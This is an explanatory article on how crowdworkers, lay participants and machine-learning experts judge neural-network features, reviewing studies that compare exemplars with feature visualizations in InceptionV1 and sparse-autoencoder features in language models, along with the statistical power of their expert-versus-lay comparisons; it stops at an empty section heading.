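# Crowdworkers and machine-learning experts as judges of neural network features

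## What do raters judge, and who counts as an expert?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained neural network computes. In much of this work, a researcher looks at which inputs activate a single part of a network and reports that the part detects, for example, dog heads, curved lines, or DNA sequences. Such a report is partly a claim that other people who look at the same evidence should see the same pattern and be able to predict which new inputs will activate the part.

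Researchers therefore test these claims on people. Some pay crowdworkers, who do short tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. Others invite lay participants (people without working knowledge of neural networks) into a laboratory, recruit machine-learning experts, or do the rating themselves. Whether the choice of raters matters depends largely on what they judge.

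### What raters look at

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple components. A unit is one of these components, such as a neuron in a language model or a channel in an image network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A channel applies the same detector at every position in an image, so researchers often average over positions to get one number. A feature is a pattern in the input that a unit, or a weighted combination of many units called a direction, responds to.

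*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads in many poses. One piece of evidence for the "dog head" label is a feature visualization, a synthetic image that activates the unit strongly. To make one, a program starts from an image, typically random noise, and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation. The dog unit's visualization has a geometry that no real dog could have, but it is still informative. The other piece of evidence is a set of exemplars, which are real photographs from a dataset that activate the unit strongly. Exemplars show what the unit responds to in practice, and they can expose a second, unrelated trigger.

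The appeal of feature visualizations is that whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. But Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) note in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that plain optimization gives noisy images, so the designers of these methods add constraints that make the images look more natural. Nobody can be sure how faithfully the resulting images show what the unit responds to.

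For text, the exemplars are passages. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature in a small language model that activates on long uppercase strings of A, T, C and G, the usual notation for DNA. All ten passages drawn at random from the feature's strongest activation range were DNA sequences. No single neuron is this specific to DNA. Even for the neuron whose activity tracks the feature most closely, DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the activating text.

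Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The classic example, from Olah and colleagues, is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Even an expert rater may fail to name a pattern in such a neuron's exemplars, because there is no single pattern to name.

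The standard explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a network represents more features than it has neurons, and it manages this by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The scheme works only if features are sparse, so that few are active at a time and their combinations rarely interfere. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the vector of activations **x** becomes

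**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁(**x**)**d**₁ + *f*₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature and each *f*(**x**) is that feature's activation, which is never negative. Training penalizes two things at once: the squared error of the reconstruction, and the sum of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most of the activations to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons the researchers obtained 4,096 features in their main run, and a rater can then look at each feature's exemplars just as he or she would look at a neuron's.

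Not everyone now accepts that neurons need this treatment. In October 2026, Cammarata, who co-wrote the cat-and-car example, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata also estimated that in one modern language model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, uses a different measure and leaves the question open. It reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), but a larger number of them. The dispute matters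 for raters because, as Cammarata concedes, the 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing", and someone has to judge that.

### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is to have people predict what activates a unit. In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, a participant sees reference images for one unit, in the fullest version nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant tries to pick which of two new photographs also activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. This forced-choice task has an objectively correct answer because the researchers recorded the unit's activation for both photographs. Guessing scores 50%.

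Participants can score above 50% without any help from the reference images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder variant in which the two pictures are copies of one photograph with a grey-looking square over different places, and the participant picks the copy that still activates the unit more. People who saw no reference images got 60% right, presumably from general hunches about which part of a picture matters. People who saw feature visualizations got 68%, so the visualizations added only about 8 of the 18 points above chance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) dropped the pair of images because of concern about such shortcuts. Its participants click on the spot in a new image where they expect the feature to be active, and a click on a spot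 of average activation scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Other studies ask raters how coherent or convincing the evidence looks. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate how well a set of synthetic images explained a set of natural ones, using a slider from −100 ("not intuitive") to +100 ("intuitive"). In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), MTurk workers saw a neuron's top ten images and rated from 1 to 5 whether a description fitted most of them. Bricken and colleagues used a more elaborate 14-point rubric that covered the annotator's confidence in an explanation, how consistently the activations matched it, and how specific it was, among other things. The median neuron scored 0 and the median SAE feature interval scored 12.

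These ratings have no correct answers, so there is no true score expected from guessing. Random slider positions would average zero, but so would the ratings of honest raters who disagree. In the experiments of Borowski and colleagues, the average rating was close to neutral while individual participants differed widely, a disagreement that could not be distinguished from noise using the mean alone. Ratings also depend on which exemplars people see. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look coherent if one inspects only the strongest examples, so their annotator scored samples from the whole range of activations.

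Raters can also test a written description more strictly than by judging whether it seems to fit. They read the description and a new input, then say whether the feature should be active. For *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts did this with 30 passages, half of which activated the neuron in question. Their averaged answers classified 27 of the 30 correctly. Guessing scores 50% here only because the passages were evenly split. If nine in ten had not activated the neuron, a rater who always answered "no" would have scored 90%. Correlations avoid this problem because random answers have a correlation of about zero with activations, whatever the split.

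*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) has crowdworkers label only whether a concept is present in an image, then correlates those labels with the neuron's activations. A low correlation can mean that the description of the neuron is wrong or that workers mislabeled the images (label noise), and the correlation by itself does not distinguish the two.

The remaining test uses no descriptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed a rater five short stretches of text and asked which one was the intruder. Four activated the same SAE feature, and the intruder did not. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four genuine examples and random tokens in the intruder, so that the highlighting wouldn't give the answer away. The correct answer is again known. Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. The method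 comes from earlier work on word lists, and it is attractive because a feature can pass even if nobody can put its meaning into a sentence.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies that report "expert" ratings define the word differently. Borowski and colleagues used the broadest criterion, accepting people who knew or had worked with convolutional neural networks, the family of image networks that includes InceptionV1. Most of these experts also knew feature visualization. *From Input to Output* (2026) used a narrower criterion, experience with the technique being tested. Two researchers who had worked with SAEs rated 40 features for plausibility without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings.

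The expert is often an author of the study. *Towards Monosemanticity* used one of its authors as the sole human annotator, blinded to whether he was scoring a neuron or an SAE feature. Paulo and Belrose themselves looked for the intruders. Unlike other specialists, an author knows how the test items were made, what the wrong answers tend to look like, and which result would be welcome. Blinding addresses only part of this problem, because the author still knows the study's design.

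The medical experts in *Explanations that Transfer* fit none of these descriptions. They know the subject of the passages, and a physician can tell whether a passage matches a clinical description without knowing anything about neural networks. In a comparison of crowdworkers with machine-learning experts, such a rater counts as a layperson but may well be the better judge of medical text.

The term "lay" is no more uniform, since it covers MTurk workers at home, paid participants in a darkened laboratory, and the three annotators whom *C²R* (2026) recruited on a university campus and described as having high-school-level English.

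### Why a gap between groups may not be about knowledge

Experts and crowdworkers usually differ in more than their knowledge of neural networks, so other factors may also contribute when their scores differ. Experts tend to work in a quiet room or at their own desks, and they may care about the result. Crowdworkers are paid for a short task and have no other connection to the project, and some of them hurry.

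In a 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the crowd consisted of MTurk workers, who each answered 18 main trials with one type of reference image. The "experts" were the paper's two first authors, who each answered 900. Zimmermann and colleagues describe these two as "familiar with the task design" and "certainly engaged", and offer their results as an upper bound on human performance. That is a fair use of the results, but they would be misleading as a test of expertise. To take invented figures, suppose that knowledge of networks makes no difference, that every attentive rater gets 70% right, and that one worker in five clicks at random and gets 50%. The experts would then score 70%, and the workers would average 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%. A reader who saw those scores labeled "expert" and "MTurk" might recruit engineers, when a better check on attention would have closed the gap.

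Equal scores can also be misleading. If researchers discard every worker who fails a practice round, they compare the experts with only the more able workers, which may hide a real advantage of training.

Borowski and colleagues tested both groups in one laboratory, which removed the difference in setting, but they paid experts €15 an hour and lay participants €10. They also simplified the instructions for the lay group, referring to the "favorite images" of a "computer program" instead of activations. Neither difference looks large, but both coincide with the difference in knowledge, so their effects can't be separated from the effect of knowledge.

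### Accuracy, confidence and the ranking of methods

Whether expertise matters involves three questions that need separate answers: whether experts answer correctly more often than lay participants, whether they are more confident and with better reason, and whether the two groups agree on which method or network is easier to understand. Measuring accuracy requires a test with a correct answer. Confidence can be recorded in any test, but checking whether it was justified also requires a correct answer.

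For comparing methods, the most important question is whether experts and lay participants rank them the same way, and the answer can be independent of how accurate each group is overall. Imagine that experts score 90% with exemplars and 80% with feature visualizations, while lay participants score 80% and 70%. Both groups do ten points better with exemplars, so a study of either group would rank the methods the same way. Now imagine that experts score 85% and 75%, while lay participants score 75% and 85%. Both groups average 80%, but experts do better with exemplars and lay participants do better with feature visualizations. Statisticians call this second pattern an interaction, which means that the groups differ in how much one condition beats another.

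An interaction between rater group and method is harder to detect than a gap between groups on one method. Suppose that each combination of group and method has its own *n* raters, whose scores have standard deviation *σ*. The gap between experts and lay participants on one method then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). The interaction is the difference between two such gaps, so its standard error is *σ*√(4/*n*), about 41% larger, and a study needs twice as many raters per combination to measure it as precisely. Having every rater judge both methods helps, because a rater's general skill at the task affects both scores and cancels out of the difference. Even so, a study with only a handful of experts may find no significant interaction because it has too few raters to detect one of moderate size.

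## Do experts beat lay people in the same laboratory test?

In the second of their two experiments, Borowski and colleagues showed experts and lay people the same images in the same laboratory. As far as they knew, this was the first comparison of the two groups on an explanation method. They expected the experts to do better, but the difference they found was not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later cited that result to support moving their own work to MTurk. However, only ten experts and thirteen lay people took part, and a comparison that small can easily miss a difference that matters.

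### One trial, step by step

The participant sits in a darkened chamber, 60 cm from the screen, with their chin on a rest. The fullest version of the display has nine weakly activating reference images on the left, nine strongly activating ones on the right, and two new photographs, the query images, between them.

Each query image has three confidence buttons, from 1 ("not confident") to 3 ("very confident"), so a single click records both the choice and the confidence. There is no time limit, but the program records the response time. A green box then marks the correct photograph, and the next trial begins.

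The reference images in a trial are either all exemplars or all feature visualizations, while the query images are always real photographs. In a plain-language summary, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as choosing which central image is more similar to those on the right. This doesn't require knowledge of neural networks, which is one reason to doubt in advance that experts would do much better than lay people.

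The researchers also made the choice as easy as they could, because they wanted to measure the best performance that the reference images could support. For each unit, they ranked 50,000 photographs by activation. In the nine-image displays, the weak query image came from the bottom 20 and the strong one from places 91 to 110, still within the top quarter of one percent.

### Ten experts, then a mixed group

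In Experiment I, ten experts judged 45 units of InceptionV1. The researchers drew 36 of the units at random and picked the other nine by hand because they looked easy to interpret. Each expert judged every unit three times, once with exemplars, once with feature visualizations and once with no reference images. The query images were different each time.

The experts chose correctly 92% of the time with exemplars and 82% of the time with feature visualizations. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars and were "very confident" much more often. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

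Exemplars may have an unfair advantage because they are photographs, like the query images. Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. The synthetic images also activated the units roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization early to even this out, they got low-contrast pictures with hardly any recognizable features.

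Experiment II added lay participants, testing 13 of them and ten experts. (A table caption in the paper gives "13 naive and 10 lay participants", but according to the methods section the 13 were the lay group.) Each person completed 160 main trials on 80 randomly sampled units, judging every unit once with exemplars and once with feature visualizations. The researchers also varied the display, showing one or nine strongly activating images, with or without weakly activating ones for contrast.

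Participants did better with richer displays, especially with exemplars. With a single strongly activating image, they got 73% right with exemplars and 64% with feature visualizations. With the fullest display, they got 91% right with exemplars and 72% with feature visualizations.

Experts and lay participants saw the same images, and the first author explained the task to each person and made sure they understood it. The remaining differences, in pay and in the wording of the instructions, probably favor different groups, since higher pay might help the experts and simpler wording might help the lay participants.

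The researchers compared the groups using an analysis of variance, which reduces each comparison to a ratio called F. The numerator reflects how far apart the averages are, and the denominator reflects how far apart they would typically be just because participants vary. If expertise made no difference, F would be about 1 on average.

Among the 23 participants, experts and lay people did not differ significantly in performance (F(1, 21) = 0.6, *p* = .44). If the two groups were equally good, 44% of such experiments would still produce a gap at least this large. The interaction between expertise and type of reference image was also not significant (F = 0.4, *p* = .53), so there was no evidence that exemplars helped one group more than the other. By contrast, the difference between exemplars and feature visualizations was very large (F = 230.2).

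The mixed group in Experiment II scored lower than the all-expert group in Experiment I, but probably not because its lay participants did worse than its experts. With feature visualizations in the fullest display, the mixed group scored 72% and the all-expert group 82%. If the ten experts in the mixed group had also scored 82%, the lay participants must have averaged about 64%. That 18-point gap would have shown clearly in the analysis of variance if it held across the displays.

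The choice of units may account for part of the drop. The lowest and highest layers, which had seemed slightly harder in Experiment I, were two of the nine layers in that experiment but two of only five in Experiment II. Experiment II also had no hand-picked units in its main trials. Neither difference explains why accuracy with exemplars hardly changed, and the two experiments differed in their units as well as their participants.

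### Ratings, confidence and degrees of expertise

Before the main trials, participants used a slider to rate how intuitive they found the feature visualizations of three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer. The researchers took all three from a published selection of especially interpretable units, so these visualizations should have seemed intuitive if any did. Yet the ten experts of Experiment I already disagreed widely, so working knowledge of networks evidently did not lead them to a common view.

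In Experiment II, participants rated how intuitive they found the images before and after the main trials. The average rating rose significantly for only one of the three units, and that increase was small. The published averages combine experts with lay participants, so we can't tell from them whether experts found the images more intuitive than lay participants did. Borowski and colleagues also averaged confidence and reaction time over both groups, so they compared experts with lay participants only on accuracy.

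Accuracy is a limited sign of understanding, because a participant can evidently pick the right image even when no one, including the researchers who built the test, can say what the unit detects. In interviews afterwards, participants mentioned colors, edges, repeated patterns and small objects as cues, and four said that their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable. When the researchers looked through the trials unit by unit, they reported often being surprised that participants had found the right photograph.

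To test whether only experts who had worked with feature visualizations had an advantage, the researchers divided the experts into three levels: those who knew convolutional networks but not feature visualization, those who had heard or read about it, and those who had used it. Accuracy with feature visualizations fell as expertise rose in Experiment I but increased with expertise in Experiment II. With exemplars, the middle level did best in both experiments.

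These patterns are based on too few people to interpret. The ten experts were spread over three levels, so each level had about three people, and some subgroups had only one. A person whose true accuracy is 82% would typically score about 6 points above or below that over 45 trials by chance alone, which is enough to create or reverse a trend.

The researchers also split the experts in Experiment I by background. Many computational neuroscientists know similar images from experiments on the brains of monkeys and rodents, so the researchers thought they might do better than specialists in computer vision or machine learning. The two groups' averages were very similar, but these groups were also small.

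Borowski and colleagues are not surprised that there was no clear trend among experts, since even lay people and experts, whose backgrounds differ much more, showed no significant difference. This argument treats the main result, the lack of a significant difference, as if it showed that the two groups perform alike.

### How big a difference could the experiment have missed?

A non-significant result means the data would not be unusual if there were no difference, but they may be equally unsurprising if there is a moderate difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reports that researchers often overlook this. In one psychology journal, 108 articles contained the words "no effect", and in almost all of them that conclusion rested on a non-significant test.

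A study by Borowski and colleagues shows why a non-significant result is not proof of no difference. They compared hand-picked with randomly chosen units and found no significant difference with exemplars (*p* = .59) or with feature visualizations (*p* = .18). When they pooled the same ten people's answers across both kinds of reference image, the advantage of hand-picked units became significant (*p* = .035).

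The size of the gap between experts and lay participants that Experiment II could reliably detect depends on how much individuals vary. The error bars in Experiment I give an estimate of this variation. They extend two standard errors each way, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants. With exemplars the bar was ±2 points, so the standard error was 1 point, which with 10 participants implies a standard deviation of about 3 points. With feature visualizations the bar was ±4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.

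It is also reasonable to assume a spread of 3 to 6 points in participants' overall scores in Experiment II. The spread is unlikely to be much smaller than 3 points, because chance alone would produce about that much among equally able people over 160 trials.

By convention, a study can "reliably" detect a difference if it would reach significance 80% of the time. For groups of 10 and 13, the smallest such gap is

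(2.08 + 0.86) × SD × √(1/10 + 1/13) ≈ 1.24 × SD

where SD is the standard deviation, 2.08 is the number of standard errors needed for significance at the 5% level, and 0.86 is the extra margin needed to get there 80% of the time. The result is a gap of about 4 points if the standard deviation is 3, and about 7 if it is 6.

The published F of 0.6 also lets us estimate the observed gap between the two groups' averages. Its square root is about 0.77, so the averages were about 0.77 standard errors apart, which is 1 or 2 points depending on the standard deviation. The table below gives the range of true gaps compatible with this result, along with two other calculations for a true gap of 3 points. Positive gaps favor whichever group scored higher in the test.

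| | SD of 3 points | SD of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap detected 80% of the time | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
| Chance of detecting a true 3-point gap | about 62% | about 20% |
| 90% confidence interval for the true gap | −1.2 to 3.1 points | −2.4 to 6.3 points |
| People per group needed to show equivalence within 3 points | 18 | 69 |

If the standard deviation is 6, an experiment like this would miss a real 3-point advantage for experts about four times out of five. The result does make a very large advantage unlikely, because the experiment would almost certainly have detected an average advantage of 10 points, even with groups this small.

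The last row of the table concerns a different kind of test, an equivalence test. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* points out that some true difference nearly always exists, so the useful question is how large it is. To address this, the researcher first decides what gap would be too small to matter, say 3 points, and then tries to reject two possibilities: that experts are better by 3 points or more, and that they are worse by 3 points or more. If the data rule out both, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. In the table, this requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −3 and 3. It does not in either column, although it comes close with a standard deviation of 3.

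Lakens gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the largest acceptable gap divided by the standard deviation, so Δ = 3/6 = 0.5. The value *z*₁ is 1.645, for a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the groups equivalent, and *z*₂ is 1.282, for an 80% chance of finding them equivalent if they are identical. The formula gives 69 people per group, and an exact calculation gives 70. If the true gap is small but not zero, the study needs more people.

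The study had only ten experts, so their average was too uncertain for extra lay participants to make up for it. Even with unlimited lay participants, the study would have needed about 35 experts.

More trials would have helped only a little. If the standard deviation were 6 points, about 3 would come from luck in the 160 trials and about 5 from real differences between people (their squares add, so 3 and 5 combine to about 6). Even with unlimited trials, the real differences would remain, and the study would still need 48 people per group.

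None of this makes the experiment badly designed, because expertise was only one of the things it tested. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend the practice, common in vision research, of testing a few people on many trials. They argue that such designs have high power to detect effects within each individual. The approach is well suited to comparing exemplars with feature visualizations, since every participant judges both. But experts and lay people are different participants, so the number of people tested limits the power to detect a difference between them.

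### Would lay participants have picked the same winner?

The evidence is much stronger for the ranking of the two kinds of reference image. The relevant result is the interaction, and the repeated trials help to measure it.

The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how much the advantage of exemplars differed between the two groups. The square root of 230.2 is about 15, so the average advantage was about 15 times its standard error. The difference between the groups' advantages has a standard error twice as large, because a sum and a difference are equally uncertain, and averaging halves the sum. The square root of the interaction's F of 0.4 is about 0.63, so the observed difference was about 0.63 of these larger standard errors. The two groups' advantages therefore differed by about 8% of the average advantage, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to about 36%.

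To express this in points, suppose that exemplars were 14 points better on average, halfway between the 9 points in the sparsest display and the 19 in the fullest. The benefit then probably differed between the groups by no more than 5 points. If it differed by 5, exemplars would have helped one group by 16.5 points and the other by 11.5, so both groups would still have done much better with exemplars. The difference would have had to be 28 points for one group to have gained nothing from them.

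So a study with lay participants alone would very likely have reached the paper's main conclusion. The same can't be assumed for two methods that are only 3 or 4 points apart, because a difference between lay people and experts that is too small to overturn a 14-point advantage could reverse a smaller one.

### From a laboratory group to a crowd

Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies "may not have to rely on selected expert participants" and could recruit larger numbers of lay people instead. They add that some caveats remain when an experiment moves from the laboratory to a crowdsourcing platform. Their suggestion is a sensible reading of their data for studies that expect a large difference between methods. Concluding that lay accuracy matches expert accuracy to within a few points would be riskier.

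The lay participants also had a good deal of help. They worked in a quiet room after a personal explanation, and judging by their answers to the catch trials, nearly all of them were paying attention. They learned the right answer after every trial, and in the interviews they stressed that this feedback helped them find new strategies. If the experts started out ahead, the lay group may have caught up during the session, and an average over all 160 trials would hide most of the early gap. Comparing the two groups' first trials with their last would show whether this happened, but the published comparison uses overall scores.

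The earlier comparison of experts with lay people offers only indirect support for Zimmermann and colleagues' decision to use a crowd. They did confirm separately that MTurk workers, like the laboratory participants, are more accurate with exemplars than with feature visualizations. But in the main experiment of their later paper, the workers got feedback only during practice, and they had to judge which of two covered-up copies of a photograph activated the unit more. The earlier comparison involved neither condition.

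Borowski and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one feature visualization method on one network, and that people's success at predicting activations doesn't show whether the images would help with other tasks, such as comparing two networks. Knowing how a visualization method tends to distort its images might help a researcher with a different method or a harder question.

The most important caveat Borowski and colleagues give for comparing experts with lay people is that the query images were extreme. One photograph activated a unit very strongly and the other hardly at all, so a careful look was often enough to choose correctly. With nine exemplars of each kind, participants were already right 91% of the time, so even perfect experts could have beaten that average by only 9 points. With feature visualizations, participants were right 72% of the time, which left experts more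 room to do better, but the activations of the two photographs were just as far apart. The team planned to use query images with closer activations next, which would give experts more opportunity to show an advantage, if they have one.

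## Do online workers match laboratory participants and the researchers themselves?

Borowski and colleagues tested people in a quiet room after a personal explanation. Anonymous workers at home get neither, so Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether they were an adequate substitute. When they repeated the laboratory test on MTurk, the workers did better with exemplars than with feature visualizations, as the laboratory participants had. In a new and harder test, two of the researchers answered the same trials as the workers. The workers scored only 1 to 6 points below them, though these two researchers were the only experts in either experiment.

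### The laboratory test, repeated on MTurk

The replication kept the laboratory task, in which a person uses reference images to pick which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly, but it was shorter and narrower. InceptionV1 has nine modules, each with several parallel branches. The laboratory experiment had sampled units from four types of branch, while the replication used only one type and so covered nine units. Zimmermann and colleagues thought this was safe because exemplars had outperformed feature visualizations in every branch. Each worker also saw only one kind of reference image, whereas every laboratory participant had seen both. Each session had one worked example, two practice trials, nine real trials and three catch trials, and took less than four minutes on average.

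The researchers chose a sample size to give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory. They expected noisier answers from online workers and made cautious assumptions, which led them to 130 people per condition. They gave each laboratory participant's set of trials to 13 workers.

The workers got 84% (±3 points) right with exemplars and 65% (±3 points) with feature visualizations. If those margins are two standard errors, as elsewhere in the paper, the 19-point gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the workers clearly did better with exemplars.

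The size of the gap is more puzzling. It was 2.1 times the laboratory gap, which was therefore only about 9 points. Careless workers can't explain this, because random clicking pulls both scores toward 50% and makes the gap smaller. Lack of practice might explain it, since a worker saw synthetic images in only a dozen or so trials, while each laboratory participant had judged 45 units with them and learned the right answer every time. Expertise might also contribute, since these laboratory participants were the ten experts of Experiment I, most of whom already knew feature visualization.

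Chance is a third possible explanation. Ten experts judging nine units gave only 90 answers per condition, so the laboratory gap for these units has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between the 19-point and 9-point gaps is therefore a little under two standard errors. This suggests that experts interpret synthetic images better than workers do, but it isn't strong enough evidence to conclude that.

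Workers who saw synthetic images also seemed more confident than the laboratory participants had been, and they answered faster. Workers who saw exemplars were about as fast as people in the laboratory. The first group may have been more confident because they saw only synthetic images. Someone who has just judged a series of photographs may notice how much harder the synthetic images are.

The replication also shared a weakness with the original task. Colin and colleagues point out that participants can sometimes choose correctly by elimination, because one of the two photographs obviously belongs with the weakly activating images. The second experiment removed the weakly activating images and gave participants a harder task.

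### Covering part of a photograph

Suppose that all of a unit's exemplars show dogs. The unit might respond to the eyes, to the whole face or to the grass behind the dog, and a participant who simply picks the photograph with a dog in it doesn't need to know which. Synthetic images are supposed to solve this problem. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether they do by changing a photograph and asking people to predict the effect. A trial works as follows:

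1. The researchers take a photograph that activates the unit very strongly.
2. A program places a square over it, 40% as wide as the picture, and fills the square with the average color of the pixels underneath. It tries every position and records the unit's activation each time.
3. The program keeps two copies. In one, the square is where it lowers the activation most, so it probably hides what the unit responds to. In the other, the square is where the activation stays highest.
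4. The participant sees the original photograph, the two copies and, in most conditions, nine reference images for the unit. He or she picks the copy that activates the unit more strongly and rates his or her confidence from 1 to 3.

To answer well, a participant has to work out what the reference images have in common and then see which copy still shows it. The researchers call this causal understanding because the participant predicts the result of an intervention. The intervention is fairly crude, as the fixed-size square is often larger or smaller than the relevant part. But it did not seem to disturb the network in general, since the network's five most likely labels before and after covering overlapped in 97.8% of the images tested.

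The experiment compared five kinds of reference image:

- **Synthetic:** nine feature visualizations, made with the widely used method that Olah and two colleagues published in 2017.
- **Natural:** nine exemplars.
- **Mixed:** five exemplars and four feature visualizations.
- **Blurred:** nine exemplars, blurred everywhere except in the one patch that matters most to the unit.
- **None:** no reference images.

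Fifty workers took part in each condition. Each worker judged 18 units, and the researchers prepared ten sets of photographs so that the results would not depend on a few pictures.

The workers got 60% right without reference images and between 66% and 68% with any of the four kinds. (The abstract gives 68% for feature visualizations, and the main text gives 67%.) The condition without reference images differed significantly from each of the others, and the paper reports no other significant difference. Even the blurred images, which nearly pointed to the answer, did not help more than ordinary exemplars.

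The experiment had about 50 people per condition, and the published margins imply a standard error of roughly 2.5 points for the difference between two conditions. It could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. The entire benefit of having reference images was about that large. The experiment would probably have missed a method that added 3 points to that benefit.

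Still, the 19-point advantage that exemplars had in the replication clearly disappeared, even though both experiments used MTurk workers and the same network. Changing the task altered the comparison between methods far more than any change of raters did.

### Rules of thumb that need no explanation

A score of 67% sounds less impressive beside what a person could achieve without thinking about the unit at all. Zimmermann and colleagues worked out the scores of four simple rules:

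- choose the copy whose square is farther from the center;
- choose the copy whose square hides less of the most prominent object;
- choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area, such as blue sky;
- choose the copy whose square covers the part that people are less likely to look at, according to a computer model of eye movements.

The object rule and the plain-area rule both scored 63%. With reference images, the workers scored only about 4 points higher than a rule that ignores the unit.

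The object rule required someone to decide which object was most prominent. Three of the researchers did this, but they found no clear answer in 58 of 180 trials, so they used random choices for those trials when calculating the score. The 63% is the average of their three scores. When the researchers took a majority vote instead, the rule scored about 70%, higher than the workers' average with any kind of reference image. That comparison is a little unfair to the workers, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes and the workers' 67% is an average of individual scores. Still, it shows that people can do well in this test by using general knowledge of photographs.

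### Two authors as the benchmark

Low scores on MTurk may mean that the workers weren't trying, so the two first authors answered every trial in all five conditions themselves. They scored 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. Like the workers, they were about equally accurate with every kind of reference image and less accurate without any.

Two people who had built the test and wanted it to work reached the low seventies at best, which is good evidence that carelessness was not the main reason for the workers' low scores. The workers' response times also support this, since they spent about 4 to 9 seconds on a trial, and longer when there were reference images to study.

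The authors' scores are weak evidence about experts in general. Each author gave 180 answers per condition, and at an accuracy of 70% their combined score has a standard error of about 2.4 points from chance alone. The lead was in the same direction in every condition, so it may well be real for these two people. But experts differ. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 6 points, which is plausible from the laboratory data, the average of two experts could easily be 8 points above or below the average of all experts. These scores are therefore compatible with expertise giving a large advantage or none.

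The two authors who served as raters had also hand-picked the practice and catch trials, and both had worked on the earlier laboratory experiment that the 18 units came from. Any advantage they had could come from knowing this test as easily as from knowing how networks behave.

Another problem is that the authors saw the same images repeatedly. They first labeled the most prominent object in each photograph, then went through the trials without reference images, with synthetic and natural ones (in opposite orders), with mixed ones and finally with blurred ones. By the end, each author had looked at every pair of copies six times, while a worker saw a pair once. The authors got no feedback on these trials, so they couldn't memorize the right answers, but they could remember their earlier choices and repeat them. That would make their scores in the different conditions more alike, which weakens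 their results as independent confirmation that all the visualizations are equally helpful.

The authors' scores are also not a firm upper limit on skill. Someone who had spent months studying the units of InceptionV1 might have done better, but no one with that experience took part.

### How often do two workers agree?

An average of 67% could arise in different ways. All workers might find the same two-thirds of the trials easy, or each might be right on a different two-thirds. To see how far people made the same choices, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

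κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of trials on which two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two workers each choose the left copy half the time, they would agree on 50% of trials by chance, so a kappa of 0.40 corresponds to agreement on 70% of trials.

The highest average kappa in the experiment was 0.40. Two workers who are each right 67% of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on 56% of trials, a kappa of about 0.12. Values well above 0.12 mean that people tend to make the same mistakes as well as the same correct choices. A kappa of 0.40 or less also means that two workers disagree on at least three trials in ten.

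Workers agreed more with the eye-movement rule than with each other. This is partly statistical: a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same picture, so two people who both tend to follow it can each match it more often than they match each other. But the result also suggests that many workers went by whatever stood out in the picture, whether or not the unit responded to it.

Workers who saw feature visualizations agreed with one another less than those who saw unaltered photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs and so take the same information from them. If so, one person's reading of a synthetic image is an especially poor guide to what others will see in it. A study with a single rater, expert or not, cannot detect such disagreement.

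Averages over many workers are more useful, but they are still rough for a single unit, since fifty answers at 67% accuracy have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. Accuracy varied between units by much more than that. Workers did very well on one unit that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern, and clearly worse than chance on another. Accuracy generally differed more between units than between kinds of reference image.

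### Crowds without experts

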